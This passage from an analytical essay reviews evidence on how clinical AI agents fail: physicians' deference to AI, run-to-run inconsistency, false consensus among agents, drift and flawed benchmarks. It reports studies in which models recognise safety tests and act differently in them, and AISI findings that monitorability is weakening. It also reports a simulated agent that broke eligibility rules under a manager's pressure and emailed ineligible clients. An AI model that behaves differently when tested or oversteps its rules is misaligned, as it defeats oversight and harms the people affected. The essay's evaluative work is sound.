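| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
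| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

These physicians had to rate every source before continuing, so they could not have skipped the evidence. They had also committed to an answer first, which should have made them harder to mislead. Even so, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Such a citation can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer.

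The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA. The result is a strong reason to test evidence displays before relying on them, but it doesn't prove that citations caused the switches.

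Seeing how an agent worked may still be better than seeing only its conclusion. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged outputs from GPT-o3 with visible tool use and from a non-agentic version. They trusted incorrect outputs from the agent at a rate of 23.9% and distrusted correct ones at a rate of 4.6%. The two errors combined were significantly less common than with the non-agentic version. The physicians stated how far they would rely on each output but did not treat patients.

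The kind of evidence probably matters more than the amount. If the hospital's own software displays the latest magnesium result beside the order, the clinician can compare the dose with a number that the agent did not select or report. A list of passages that the agent chose to support its answer does not provide this independent check. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should flag weak search results, distinguish sources that prove an answer from those that only match its topic, and require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. Nobody has yet tested these suggestions with CORA.

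### Short reviews of rare errors

Participants in the Pakistani trial had 12.5 minutes per case and still missed errors. Clinical review is often quicker. The clinicians who check settings for deep brain stimulators spend five minutes per patient on the whole task. The trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, lists time constraints, fatigue during long shifts and pressure for efficiency among the conditions that can make automation bias worse. The investigators assumed this at the outset, and the trial did not vary the time available.

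The medical education review reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Time pressure should have a similar effect, since clinicians can't complete a four-minute check in a two-minute review. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. In a separate comparison of such systems, the software drafted a note for a 15-minute encounter in about one minute. A hospital that schedules clinicians by drafting speed will leave them too little time to edit.

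Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate limited attention. Someone with several duties tends to give less attention to the one that seems to be going well. If comparing an order with the record took one minute and one order in 500 were wrong, a clinician who checked every order would spend more than eight hours for each error encountered, while other patients waited.

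Missed errors also make the agent seem better than it is. If e is the agent's true error rate, the clinician notices errors at a rate of only e × c. If one order in 100 is wrong and the clinician catches 24% of the wrong orders, the agent appears to be wrong about once in 417 orders. The clinician then has less reason to open the record, which lowers r and makes the agent appear even safer. An occasional audit by someone else would correct this impression.

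The existing experiments can't show how strong this effect is, because their error rates were high. In the Pakistan study, half of the recommendations given to the physicians who received flawed advice were wrong. In the mammography study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. The first ten mammography suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but no group saw early mistakes. A trial closer to hospital practice would give clinicians hundreds of orders to approve, with one or two wrong, and vary the time allowed.

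### When clinicians catch the errors

Physicians in the CORA study rejected 23 of the 25 wrong answers that had no apparent support. Reviewers can do even better when they can examine the patient or specimen themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. They lost accuracy after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of these (0.2% of the total) met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The comparable rate in the CORA study was 3.1% (23 right answers abandoned in 736 decisions).

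Pathologists examine the tissue themselves, so they don't have to rely on the AI's account of it. But the 0.6% is calculated over all observations, including those in which the AI was right and pathologists had no error to reject. It measures how much harm the assistance did in that trial, not how often pathologists rejected a wrong answer.

Human review of written drafts can also work well. *For the record* cites a study in which it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence odd enough for a reader to notice. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard for human readers to identify. LLM judges are also weak at identifying omissions, so a human and an automated reviewer may both miss them.

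*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the pilots in live clinics, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. This is evidence that they paid attention to the drafts, but the studies usually measure message length and the amount of text changed. A clinician can edit a reply heavily by shortening it and softening its tone, and still leave a wrong dose in place.

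## Failures that no single run shows

Clinicians and LLM judges usually review an agent's drafts one run at a time, but some failures appear only across several runs. Suppose a hospital allows either 1 or 2 grams of magnesium for a level of 1.4 mg/dL. Either order would pass review, but an agent that switches between them from run to run treats identical patients differently. No single patient's outcome can show that a predicted 20% risk of sepsis was wrong, but if only 80 of 1,000 patients with that prediction develop sepsis, the prediction was far too high.

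In both examples, correctness has to be judged across a set of runs, so a reviewer needs to see the whole set. Reading one run more closely does not help, because a system that works correctly could have produced the same run.

### Running the same task again

An agent that gets a task right once may not do so the next time. If it succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance that all k runs succeed is

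pass^k = p^k.

If an agent is right 95% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it gets the same task right eight times in a row is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. It therefore has about a one-in-three chance of making at least one mistake in eight attempts. A tester who tries the task once will probably see a success.

Benchmarks contain tasks of varying difficulty. If there are T tasks and the agent succeeds on task t with probability p_t, then

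pass^k = (1/T) Σ p_t^k,

which is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power k. On *PhysicianBench*, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks in an average run. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have completed about 10% of them in all three runs (0.463³). It actually completed 28%, because it solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Even so, about 40% of the successes in an average run were on tasks that it failed in at least one other run.

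An agent's average score does not show whether its failures are predictable. To measure this, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, defined outcome consistency as

C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)².

Two agents can each pass 90% of runs but differ in consistency (C). An agent that always fails the same tenth of the tasks and passes the rest has a C of 1, while one with a 10% chance of failing any given task has a C of 0.64. A benchmark that runs each task once would give both about 90%. A hospital could keep the first agent away from the tasks it always fails, but it couldn't do this with the second, which can fail on any task. C has to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails every run also has a C of 1.

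Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability, which combined consistency, robustness, and predictability, improved much less than accuracy.

Medical benchmarks still rely heavily on single runs. Chatrath and colleagues ran each case once for their main results and repeated cases only for separate reliability measures. MedAgentBench also allows one attempt per task, because a single wrong action can have serious consequences. That seems a better reason to repeat each task, since one attempt can't show how often the wrong action would occur.

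### Different orders under the same verdict

Repeating a task and comparing only pass or fail can still miss changes in what the agent does. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs and compared the orders the agents produced. They tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, for a total of 1,000 runs.

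| Number of tasks, out of 50 | Qwen, temperature 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent placed an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order in some runs, none in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Clinical content of the order differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed, verdict stayed the same | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |

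"Order" here includes any entry the agent tried to write to the record. In one task, Llama had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. In one run it entered both numbers under the code for systolic pressure, in another it entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, and in a third it entered 77 under the diastolic code. In another task, one run ordered a gram of magnesium, while another submitted an observation instead of a drug order.

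Some orders differed only in the address the agent sent them to. Bellibatlu and colleagues submitted the same order to both addresses on the benchmark's own record server, which created the order at one address and rejected it at the other. MedAgentBench acknowledges both orders, so neither trajectory shows that a hospital would have lost one of them.

In 36 of the 38 cases in the table's last row, the unchanged verdict was "fail". In the other two, the agent passed all five runs, and its orders differed only in the wording of a label. No agent passed every run of a task while changing the substance of its order, so the study shows that weak agents fail in different ways but not that good agents succeed with different orders. The variation still matters because a developer who sees a wrong dose in one run might fix it and never learn that the agent omits the drug in other runs.

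Both models were compressed to run on local hardware, and their average pass rates were between 18% and 31%. Writing requests by hand caused many of these errors, and *MedAgentBench v2*, a revised set-up that Bellibatlu and colleagues cite, also removes that step.

Stronger models also vary between runs. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) describes five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about hospital records, such as which drug a patient would receive next. The overall score stayed between 59.3 and 59.6, but the model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 70.8% of the questions. It received the same score in all five runs on 80.9% of the questions, so on about 10% the answer changed without affecting the score. These were predictions rather than orders, but they show that a model's average score can stay steady while its individual answers change.

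Setting the temperature to zero reduces variation but is not guaranteed to eliminate it. Bellibatlu and colleagues got identical text from every repeated call at temperature zero when the machine handled one request at a time. When other requests shared the server, as they would in a busy hospital, 4 of 12 test conditions produced more than one text. The differences were in wording and changed no orders. An agent also has more chances to differ in ten runs than in five, so Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting the share of pairs of runs that disagree. For Llama, this share rose from 33% at the lower temperature to 78% at the higher one.

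### Many tasks at once

Tests that give an agent one task at a time cannot show what happens when many arrive together. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested batches of 5 to 80 tasks. Each task involved finding a research abstract, extracting a field from a discharge note or calculating a dose. In one arrangement, a single agent received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker agent with one tool, then merged the answers.

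Across four models, the single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% in batches of 5 tasks to 16.6% in batches of 80, while the orchestrated group's fell from 90.6% to 65.3%. The best model, GPT-4.1-mini, stayed above 91% at every batch size in the orchestrated group, but fell from 96% to 33.9% as a single agent.

Klang and colleagues suggest that unrelated material distracts the single agent, whereas each worker reads only what its task requires. With 80 tasks, the single GPT-4.1-mini agent processed 3.9 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while the orchestrated group processed 60,000. A pharmacist who found one wrong dose from the large batch would see a calculation error, with no sign that the other 79 tasks had contributed to it. To detect their effect, someone would have to run the same calculation in a small batch.

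The size of the collapse is specific to this experiment, which used old models and accepted only exact matches. Several large batches from the two weakest models contained no valid output, which hospital staff would notice immediately. A hospital can also start a new conversation for each task, though this is harder when one agent follows a patient through a long admission and the relevant record keeps growing.

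Heavy load can also reduce the information an agent receives. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a decision service that had to respond within 100 to 150 milliseconds. When its data sources slowed down, the service skipped some of the data and switched to a simpler model. Response times and error rates stayed normal while decisions got worse. Only comparing slow periods with the quality of later decisions revealed the problem.

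In another of Pandey's cases, a service answered the same access request differently depending on whether it came through a user interface or from another program. Each channel looked acceptable until somebody compared them. These cases are one engineer's accounts of systems outside healthcare, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

### Errors that pass between agents

Klang's workers handled separate tasks, but many medical systems give several agents the same case, assign them roles such as radiologist or surgeon, and have them discuss it before another agent combines their answers. An agent can then reach a wrong conclusion by reasoning correctly from another agent's wrong information, and its own run will look sound.

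*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six such systems on 14,400 cases drawn from medical question sets, half of them with images. An LLM auditor checked the agents' discussion at fixed points for ten kinds of failure.

In 16.6% of cases, an agent introduced a fact or visual finding that the source did not support, usually on first reading. In one pathology case, an agent initially chose the right answer but mistook the specimen label in the image for a surgical clamp. The group then discussed the image as a surgical scene and agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. Anyone who read only the later messages would have seen several specialists in agreement and would have had to look at the image to find the mistake.

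Groups also overrode a correct minority in 5.1% of cases. In one case, a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the final answer followed two other agents that considered them normal. In 28.8% of cases, the agent that combined the views accepted one because of its author's role, without checking the evidence. This happened in 35.3% of first-round syntheses and 68.8% of third-round ones. Cases that reach a third round are probably more disputed, so the increase doesn't prove that longer discussion causes the bias.

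Agents repeated their initial views in 98.4% of cases, but this is a limited measure of harm because an agent that was right at the start does no harm by repeating itself. The auditor was somewhat too strict. Medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags they reviewed, and found only six failures among 200 instances that it had passed.

None of these systems used an EHR, but the same thing could happen in one. Suppose one agent summarizes the chart, a second chooses the dose and a third places the order. If the first writes a magnesium level of 1.4 instead of 1.9, the other two can do their work correctly and the patient still gets a drug they don't need. Only someone who compares the summary with the laboratory entry will find the error. In a similar case from Pandey, the first step of a process matched a client to a near-duplicate record, and every later step passed its own checks. Unusual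 patterns in later decisions revealed the error after several days.

### Changes over time

Even a well-tested agent can get worse after approval if its model is updated, if the patients or measurements it deals with change, or if staff change how and when they record information. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, separates vendors' updates from local changes because the two may need different monitoring.

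Developers can update a model without changing its name. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, notes that "GPT-4" referred to a series of versions, and that its accuracy on one prime-number identification test fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. According to *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*, hospital teams often can't reliably detect such changes on their own. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks would expose many of these changes, if the set covers the behavior that changed.

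Detecting a change in the data requires a different comparison. Suppose the laboratory installs a new analyzer that reads magnesium 0.1 mg/dL too low. The agent now orders magnesium for patients whose true level is just above the threshold. In every trajectory, the reported level is low and the order is correct for that level. The fixed test set contains old results, so it shows no change either. A rise in the share of patients who get magnesium reveals the problem. Xu and colleagues cite a real example of a sudden shift, in which alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model rose 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case.

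A workflow change can delay lab results from reaching the record, even if the patients and the analyzer stay the same. If the morning's magnesium level arrives after the agent's scheduled run, the agent uses the previous evening's. Each run may still comply with a rule that results be no more than 24 hours old, but more doses are now based on outdated levels.

The most detailed evidence on such changes concerns predictors, which do not carry out tasks with tools as agents do. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems that estimated risks or supported diagnosis in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. The systems' models and decision thresholds stayed the same throughout, so any decline had to come from the conditions of use.

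Kopanitsa tracked discrimination, meaning how well a system ranks patients by risk, and calibration, meaning whether its stated risks match what happens. AUROC measures discrimination. Calibration can be described by a line,

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the predicted risk and q is the observed risk. Perfect calibration gives an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it stays the same if every risk is distorted but the ranking is preserved.

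| System | AUROC: validation → first 6 months → later | Calibration slope: same periods | Usual wait for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Risk from imaging | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 7–30 days |

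In the deterioration and sepsis systems, AUROC barely changed in the first six months while calibration was already getting worse. Kopanitsa calls this silent calibration failure. The deterioration system's later intercept was −0.36. If this and the slope of 0.71 describe the same calibration line, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 8%. A hospital that uses a fixed threshold to call for help would therefore act on inaccurate risk estimates, even though the system still appeared to rank patients well. The imaging system is a partial exception because its AUROC fell noticeably from the start.

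The decline in calibration was associated more with workflow than with patient characteristics. Calibration worsened as more inputs were missing, especially recent vital signs and laboratory results still pending when the prediction ran, while changes in demographics had little association with the decline. This is a correlation within one organization, so a third factor, such as new record software, could have caused both the missing inputs and the poorer calibration.

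Missing data can be detected as soon as the system makes a prediction, but outcomes arrive days or weeks later. A hospital that waits for outcomes before checking accuracy will keep using a faulty system until they arrive. Outcomes can also mislead once staff act on the predictions. If a correct warning leads to early treatment and the patient never deteriorates, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

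The calibration result does not apply directly to agents that give no probabilities, although an agent that acts on a predictor's risk score inherits the score's errors. The findings on missing data and late outcomes are more relevant, because agents read the same records and their mistakes can also take weeks to affect a patient. Agents may be less stable than these predictors because a vendor can replace the underlying model at any time.

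### What averages leave out

Hospitals that track only average accuracy can miss all of these changes. If a group of tasks makes up a share w of the total and its accuracy falls by d, overall accuracy falls by only w × d. Suppose an agent handles 950 routine tasks a week with 99% accuracy and 50 complex ones with 60%, for an overall accuracy of about 97%. If accuracy on the complex tasks drops to 40%, overall accuracy falls by one percentage point. Chance alone typically moves it by about half a point from week to week, so staff could easily overlook the drop.

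Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, propose monitoring at three scopes instead:

| Scope | What the monitor checks | Example with magnesium |
|---|---|---|
| Within-run | Steps or documents in one run | Reported level differs from the EHR's response |
| Cross-run | One run against other runs | Agent orders the drug far more often on one ward than on similar wards |
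| Structural | Whether the system's parts are connected and handle everything they should | New results never reach the agent |

For cross-run checks, they compare a run's average x with the mean m and standard deviation s of all the other runs:

z = (x − m) / s.

Most of the monitors compare each run with the others and flag it when its z-score is more than 2 in the direction that indicates a problem. Excluding the run from its own baseline keeps an extreme result from distorting the comparison. But a fault that affects every run equally makes none of them stand out, so after a model update a hospital would also need to compare the new runs with earlier ones.

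Boston and colleagues tried this on an unfinished system that audits financial documents. They used 120 synthetic sets of documents, 100 of which also had a version with one deliberate error, for a total of 220 runs. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, of which 10,136 were within-run, 97 were cross-run and 220 were structural. Nearly all the within-run findings came from one known defect, which made the system read every document as an invoice. The monitors rated 23 of the cross-run findings as critical, and these would have been hard to find among thousands of minor ones in a single list.

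The experiment illustrates the three scopes but is weak evidence that they detect failures. The structural finding was an artifact of hidden macOS files, which had doubled the expected document count. Of the 97 cross-run findings, 74 came from a monitor that the paper elsewhere lists as within-run. The monitors also could not distinguish runs with deliberate errors from clean runs, because the system's existing defects masked any difference.

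Boston and colleagues also treat variation between runs as a signal. They measure it by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.02 for the main within-run monitor, 1.25 for the cross-run monitors and 0 for the structural monitor. The high value mostly reflects that the cross-run monitors rarely fired, since a monitor that fired once in a random 41% of runs would have a coefficient of about 1.2. The low values come from faults that recurred in every run. An agent that skips the magnesium lookup every time would be just as consistent, so repeating the task would never expose the omission.

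## Why testing before deployment misses these failures

The argument that testing before deployment misses invisible failures rests on five claims: tests are few and harmful failures are rare, the test environment differs from the hospital, the measurements can be wrong without anyone noticing, some models recognize when they are being tested, and deployment changes the people and the workflow around the agent. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

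### Few tests and rare failures

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n tests show no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

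This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial suffers a suspected side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. The same guidance tells reviewers to check how thorough the detection methods were, because researchers who barely looked for side effects would also find none.

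Thoroughness can go into the formula. Let d be the share of failures that the checker detects, counting only those that a reviewer then confirms. Each test now reveals a failure with probability pd instead of p, so (1 − pd)ⁿ = 0.05 and

p ≈ 3/(nd).

With a perfect checker, 300 clean tests bound the error rate at 1%. If the checker detects half of all failures, the bound is 2%. If d is 0, as it is for a judge that reads only the closing report after a skipped lookup, there is no bound, and the clean result is compatible with any error rate. For an agent that places 10,000 orders, these bounds correspond to the following numbers of wrong orders:

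| Clean tests | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | up to 100 | up to 200 | no bound |
| 3,000 | up to 10 | up to 20 | no bound |
| 30,000 | up to 1 | up to 2 | no bound |

These are upper limits rather than estimates, and the agent may make no errors at all. But a hospital that wants assurance needs the upper limit to be low. Bajaj proposes a "failure budget" of one weighted failure per 1,000 requests for uses such as medical triage, with each critical failure counting as three. That allows one critical failure in 3,000 requests. To show with 95% confidence that an agent stays within this budget, a tester would need 9,000 tests with no detected failures if the checker is perfect, or 18,000 if it detects half of the failures.

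Current benchmarks are far smaller. A perfect score on the 75 tasks of *HealthAgentBench* would put an upper bound of 4% on the error rate. Only three MedAgentBench tasks require a drug order, which is too few for the approximation, and the exact bound is 63%. With the 15 medication tasks that Ghafouri added, the bound falls to 15%, or up to about 1,500 wrong orders in 10,000.

The tests are also not fully independent, because tasks in the same MedAgentBench category give similar instructions for different patients. In the extreme case, a fault affects every task in a category alike. The ten categories then amount to only ten independent tests, and the bound rises to 26%.

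Testers can improve on these numbers by concentrating on difficult cases. If errors were ten times as likely in the tested cases as in ordinary work, 300 tests without an error would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the ordinary error rate. But the factor of ten would be a guess, and testers cannot target difficulties they have not thought of, such as an unusual unit.

The premise therefore holds for current benchmarks, although developers could afford many more runs. Establishing the right outcome for each task is the main expense. Improving the checker also helps, because doubling d halves the bound, just as doubling the number of tests does.

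### Differences between the test environment and the hospital

A test environment, or sandbox, imitates the systems an agent will use. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) describes how this imitation can go wrong. Voroshilov placed an agent in a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm and asked it to email a performance update to eligible clients. The agent used filters to search the firm's 415 contact records, much as a hospital agent searches an EHR.

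During piloting, Voroshilov found four defects:

- If the agent phrased a search in a form that the sandbox did not recognize, it received an empty list instead of an error message, as if nobody matched.
- If it misspelled the name of a field, the sandbox ignored that filter and returned the entire database.
- Every request for a client's portfolio returned the same plausible figures, so the agent could not notice that it had looked up the wrong one.
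- A broader search returned only the fifty contacts who best met the rules, so the agent could not have reached ineligible people even if it had tried.

The first defect would be dangerous in a medical test. If a sandbox fault returns an empty list when an agent searches for a patient's allergies, the agent may reasonably conclude that the record contains none, and a grader would blame the agent. The fourth defect instead makes an unsafe agent look safe. No failing test revealed it. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, and threw out 51 runs in all.

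MedAgentBench is designed to acknowledge orders without saving them. Its server takes about 90 seconds to start, and restarting it for each of 300 tasks would add seven and a half hours if the tasks ran one after another. To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues check only that an order is in a readable format and never send it to the server. Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed that the server held none of the 189 orders for services, such as tests and referrals, after their agents sent them over 1,000 runs.

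This matters most for agents that check their work. An agent that reopened the record in MedAgentBench to verify its magnesium order would find no order, and might order again or report a failure. The benchmark therefore cannot reward this kind of checking, which would expose a lost order in a hospital.

The records are also tidier than real ones. Jiang and colleagues removed procedures and diagnoses with missing details, replaced missing quantities with the number one, and left out drugs prescribed for use as needed. These choices were reasonable because a benchmark needs unambiguous answers. But Kopanitsa's study of hospital predictors linked missing inputs to worse performance, and testing an agent on records without gaps cannot show how it handles missing data.

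Developers can fix such differences once they know about them. *PhysicianBench* runs each task in its own isolated container, with a separate record server and a database that saves what the agent writes. The agent can therefore check its own orders, and one task cannot contaminate the next. This removes the main defect of MedAgentBench, unsaved orders, so that criticism does not apply to newer tests. But a sandbox may still have other defects, and until someone discovers them, its results look as sound as those from a good one.

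### Errors in the measurements

Researchers can also make mistakes when they turn trajectories into results, and these mistakes may not produce an error message. One of Voroshilov's summary tables omitted a rule, so breaches of it in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zeros. Another analysis counted emails that a safeguard had blocked as sent, which reversed the result of a comparison between safeguards. Voroshilov corrected both errors, but the published paper still contains a discrepancy. According to the abstract, the agent contacted ineligible people in two of fifteen runs after six requests from a manager, but the results table gives four of fifteen.

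Bajaj's paper on measurement failures contains a measurement failure in its own worked example of a failure budget. In the example, a credit service has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests. With weights of three and two, that is 0.05 weighted failures per 1,000 requests, or 5% of the budget, which the paper's scale classes as healthy. The paper instead reports 50% and a warning. This error is on the cautious side, but the same error in the other direction would hide a problem from a manager who saw only the percentage.

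The budget also counts only observed failures, so an agent whose failures all go undetected would use 0% of it.

Benchmark scores can mislead for other reasons. A model scores higher if its training data include the test tasks, and Bajaj points out that the usual training measurements cannot distinguish this from real improvement. Jiang and colleagues made their tasks and code public in January 2025, so later models may have trained on them. A benchmark can also give the same score to outcomes that differ greatly in seriousness. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a benchmark for web agents that gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

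Other measurements are accurate but narrow. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents. Technical metrics appeared in 83% of them, safety metrics in 53% and human-centered metrics in 30%. Only 15% combined technical and human-centered metrics. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues add that, in the same review, 5% of papers assessed behavior over time.

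*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a larger review, supports the last figure. It classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. The largest group, 105 papers, concerned the agent's behavior, and only 14 (about 5%) concerned whether a validation result remains true over time. A single reviewer selected these papers. Both reviews cover published research rather than vendors' private tests, and they measure how much attention each subject receives, not the quality of the work.

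A measurement can be narrow without being faulty, and a hospital that knows a benchmark ignores behavior over time can take this into account. The reviews therefore support this premise less strongly than the errors in Voroshilov's tables do. The gap becomes an invisible failure only when someone treats a high score as evidence about something the benchmark did not measure.

Measurements can fail silently, but how often they do is unclear. Bajaj attributes 10% of 50 incidents to faulty evaluation, but 14 of the 50 are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymized cases. Bajaj expects such failures to be underreported, because a faulty evaluation triggers no alert and users seldom trace a problem back to it.

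### Agents that recognize a test

A test predicts how an agent will behave in a hospital only if the agent would act the same way in both settings. Language models increasingly mention in their recorded reasoning that a situation looks like a test. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost never doing this to doing it nearly as often as American models within a few months. OpenAI found that o3 and its later models reasoned more about how a task is graded or supervised over parts of training that were meant only to improve their abilities.

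Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) covers OpenAI's December post *How we measure alignment* (2026). More capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. A new generation of models may therefore detect that a test is artificial even if the previous generation did not.

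The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reached a related conclusion in the same week. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. Monitoring involves more than whether a model recognizes tests, but both affect how far a hospital can rely on a model's behavior under observation.

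In the best comparison available, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models behaved worse in a safety test than in similar situations in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the reverse of the common worry that models behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Infobae reports that the test measured whether agents respect warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymized logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

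What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether they recognized it. Infobae gives the success rates:

| What the model took the test to measure | Runs in which it respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Whether it respects warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Whether it resists malicious instructions (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All runs | 46.1% |

A model that thought the warning was an attacker's trick had a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to the success rate. Naming the evaluation's correct purpose substantially raised the rate, and naming a wrong purpose substantially lowered it. This experiment is better evidence of cause than the table, although test runs were only approximately matched to real ones.

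None of these findings concern clinical agents. The comparison with real use involved coding, and the other results come from general tests of models. A medical benchmark does contain possible clues that it is a test, such as computer-generated names and a server that accepts orders without saving them. An agent that noticed them might wrongly guess that the test is about refusing unsafe requests and withhold an order it would have placed in a hospital, or it might guess the purpose correctly and take more care than usual. Both possibilities are speculative, and for clinical agents this premise is the least certain of the five.

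If an agent receives exactly the same information in a test as in the hospital, it has no basis for behaving differently. Developers can get close to matching the two. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* found that models suspected a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Realistic simulations are harder to build for agents than for chatbots, because the software has to generate a believable response to every new tool call, and an inconsistent response may reveal the test.

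### What changes once the agent is in use

A test environment could copy a hospital's software and records perfectly and still leave out the way staff instruct the agent. Voroshilov's main experiment shows how much this can matter. In one version, the agent's standing instructions named its task and allowed it to contact only current clients who were classed as professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the other, they stated only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". In both, a simulated manager complained six times that too few people had received the email, but never told the agent to ignore a rule.

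The agent contacted ineligible people in four of fifteen runs when the conditions were stated. With the vague instructions, it did so in thirteen of fifteen and reached up to 220 people, although only 14 were eligible. Each email was well written and correctly calculated, so a reviewer who read them one at a time would have missed the error, which was in the choice of recipients.

Which rule the agent broke also depended on the firm's data. When dropping the investor requirement would have added plenty of recipients, the agent dropped it and followed the consent rule. In another version of the database, only dropping the consent rule would have added many people, and the agent dropped that rule in all fifteen runs. Two hospitals using the same agent and instructions might similarly see different failures because their records differ.

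MedAgentBench always supplies the kind of detail that the vague instructions left out, such as the threshold and the dosing rule. It does not test how an agent would behave if a hospital told it only to "help the ward with electrolyte replacement."

The experiment is still a simulation of one financial firm, and it mainly used a single model. Voroshilov, who has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance, scored the breaches alone. The experiment shows that instructions can determine whether an agent follows the rules, but not how often real staff write bad instructions.

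There is less evidence from deployments. Jafari Meimandi describes systems in healthcare, finance and retail that did well on technical metrics but failed in use because of human, temporal and contextual factors that nobody had measured. According to Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, some of these systems reached 90% to 95% accuracy in controlled tests, but then had limited adoption and a negligible effect on workflow. These cases support the claim that test scores do not predict usefulness. They are weaker evidence about hidden errors, because a rarely used tool harms few patients.

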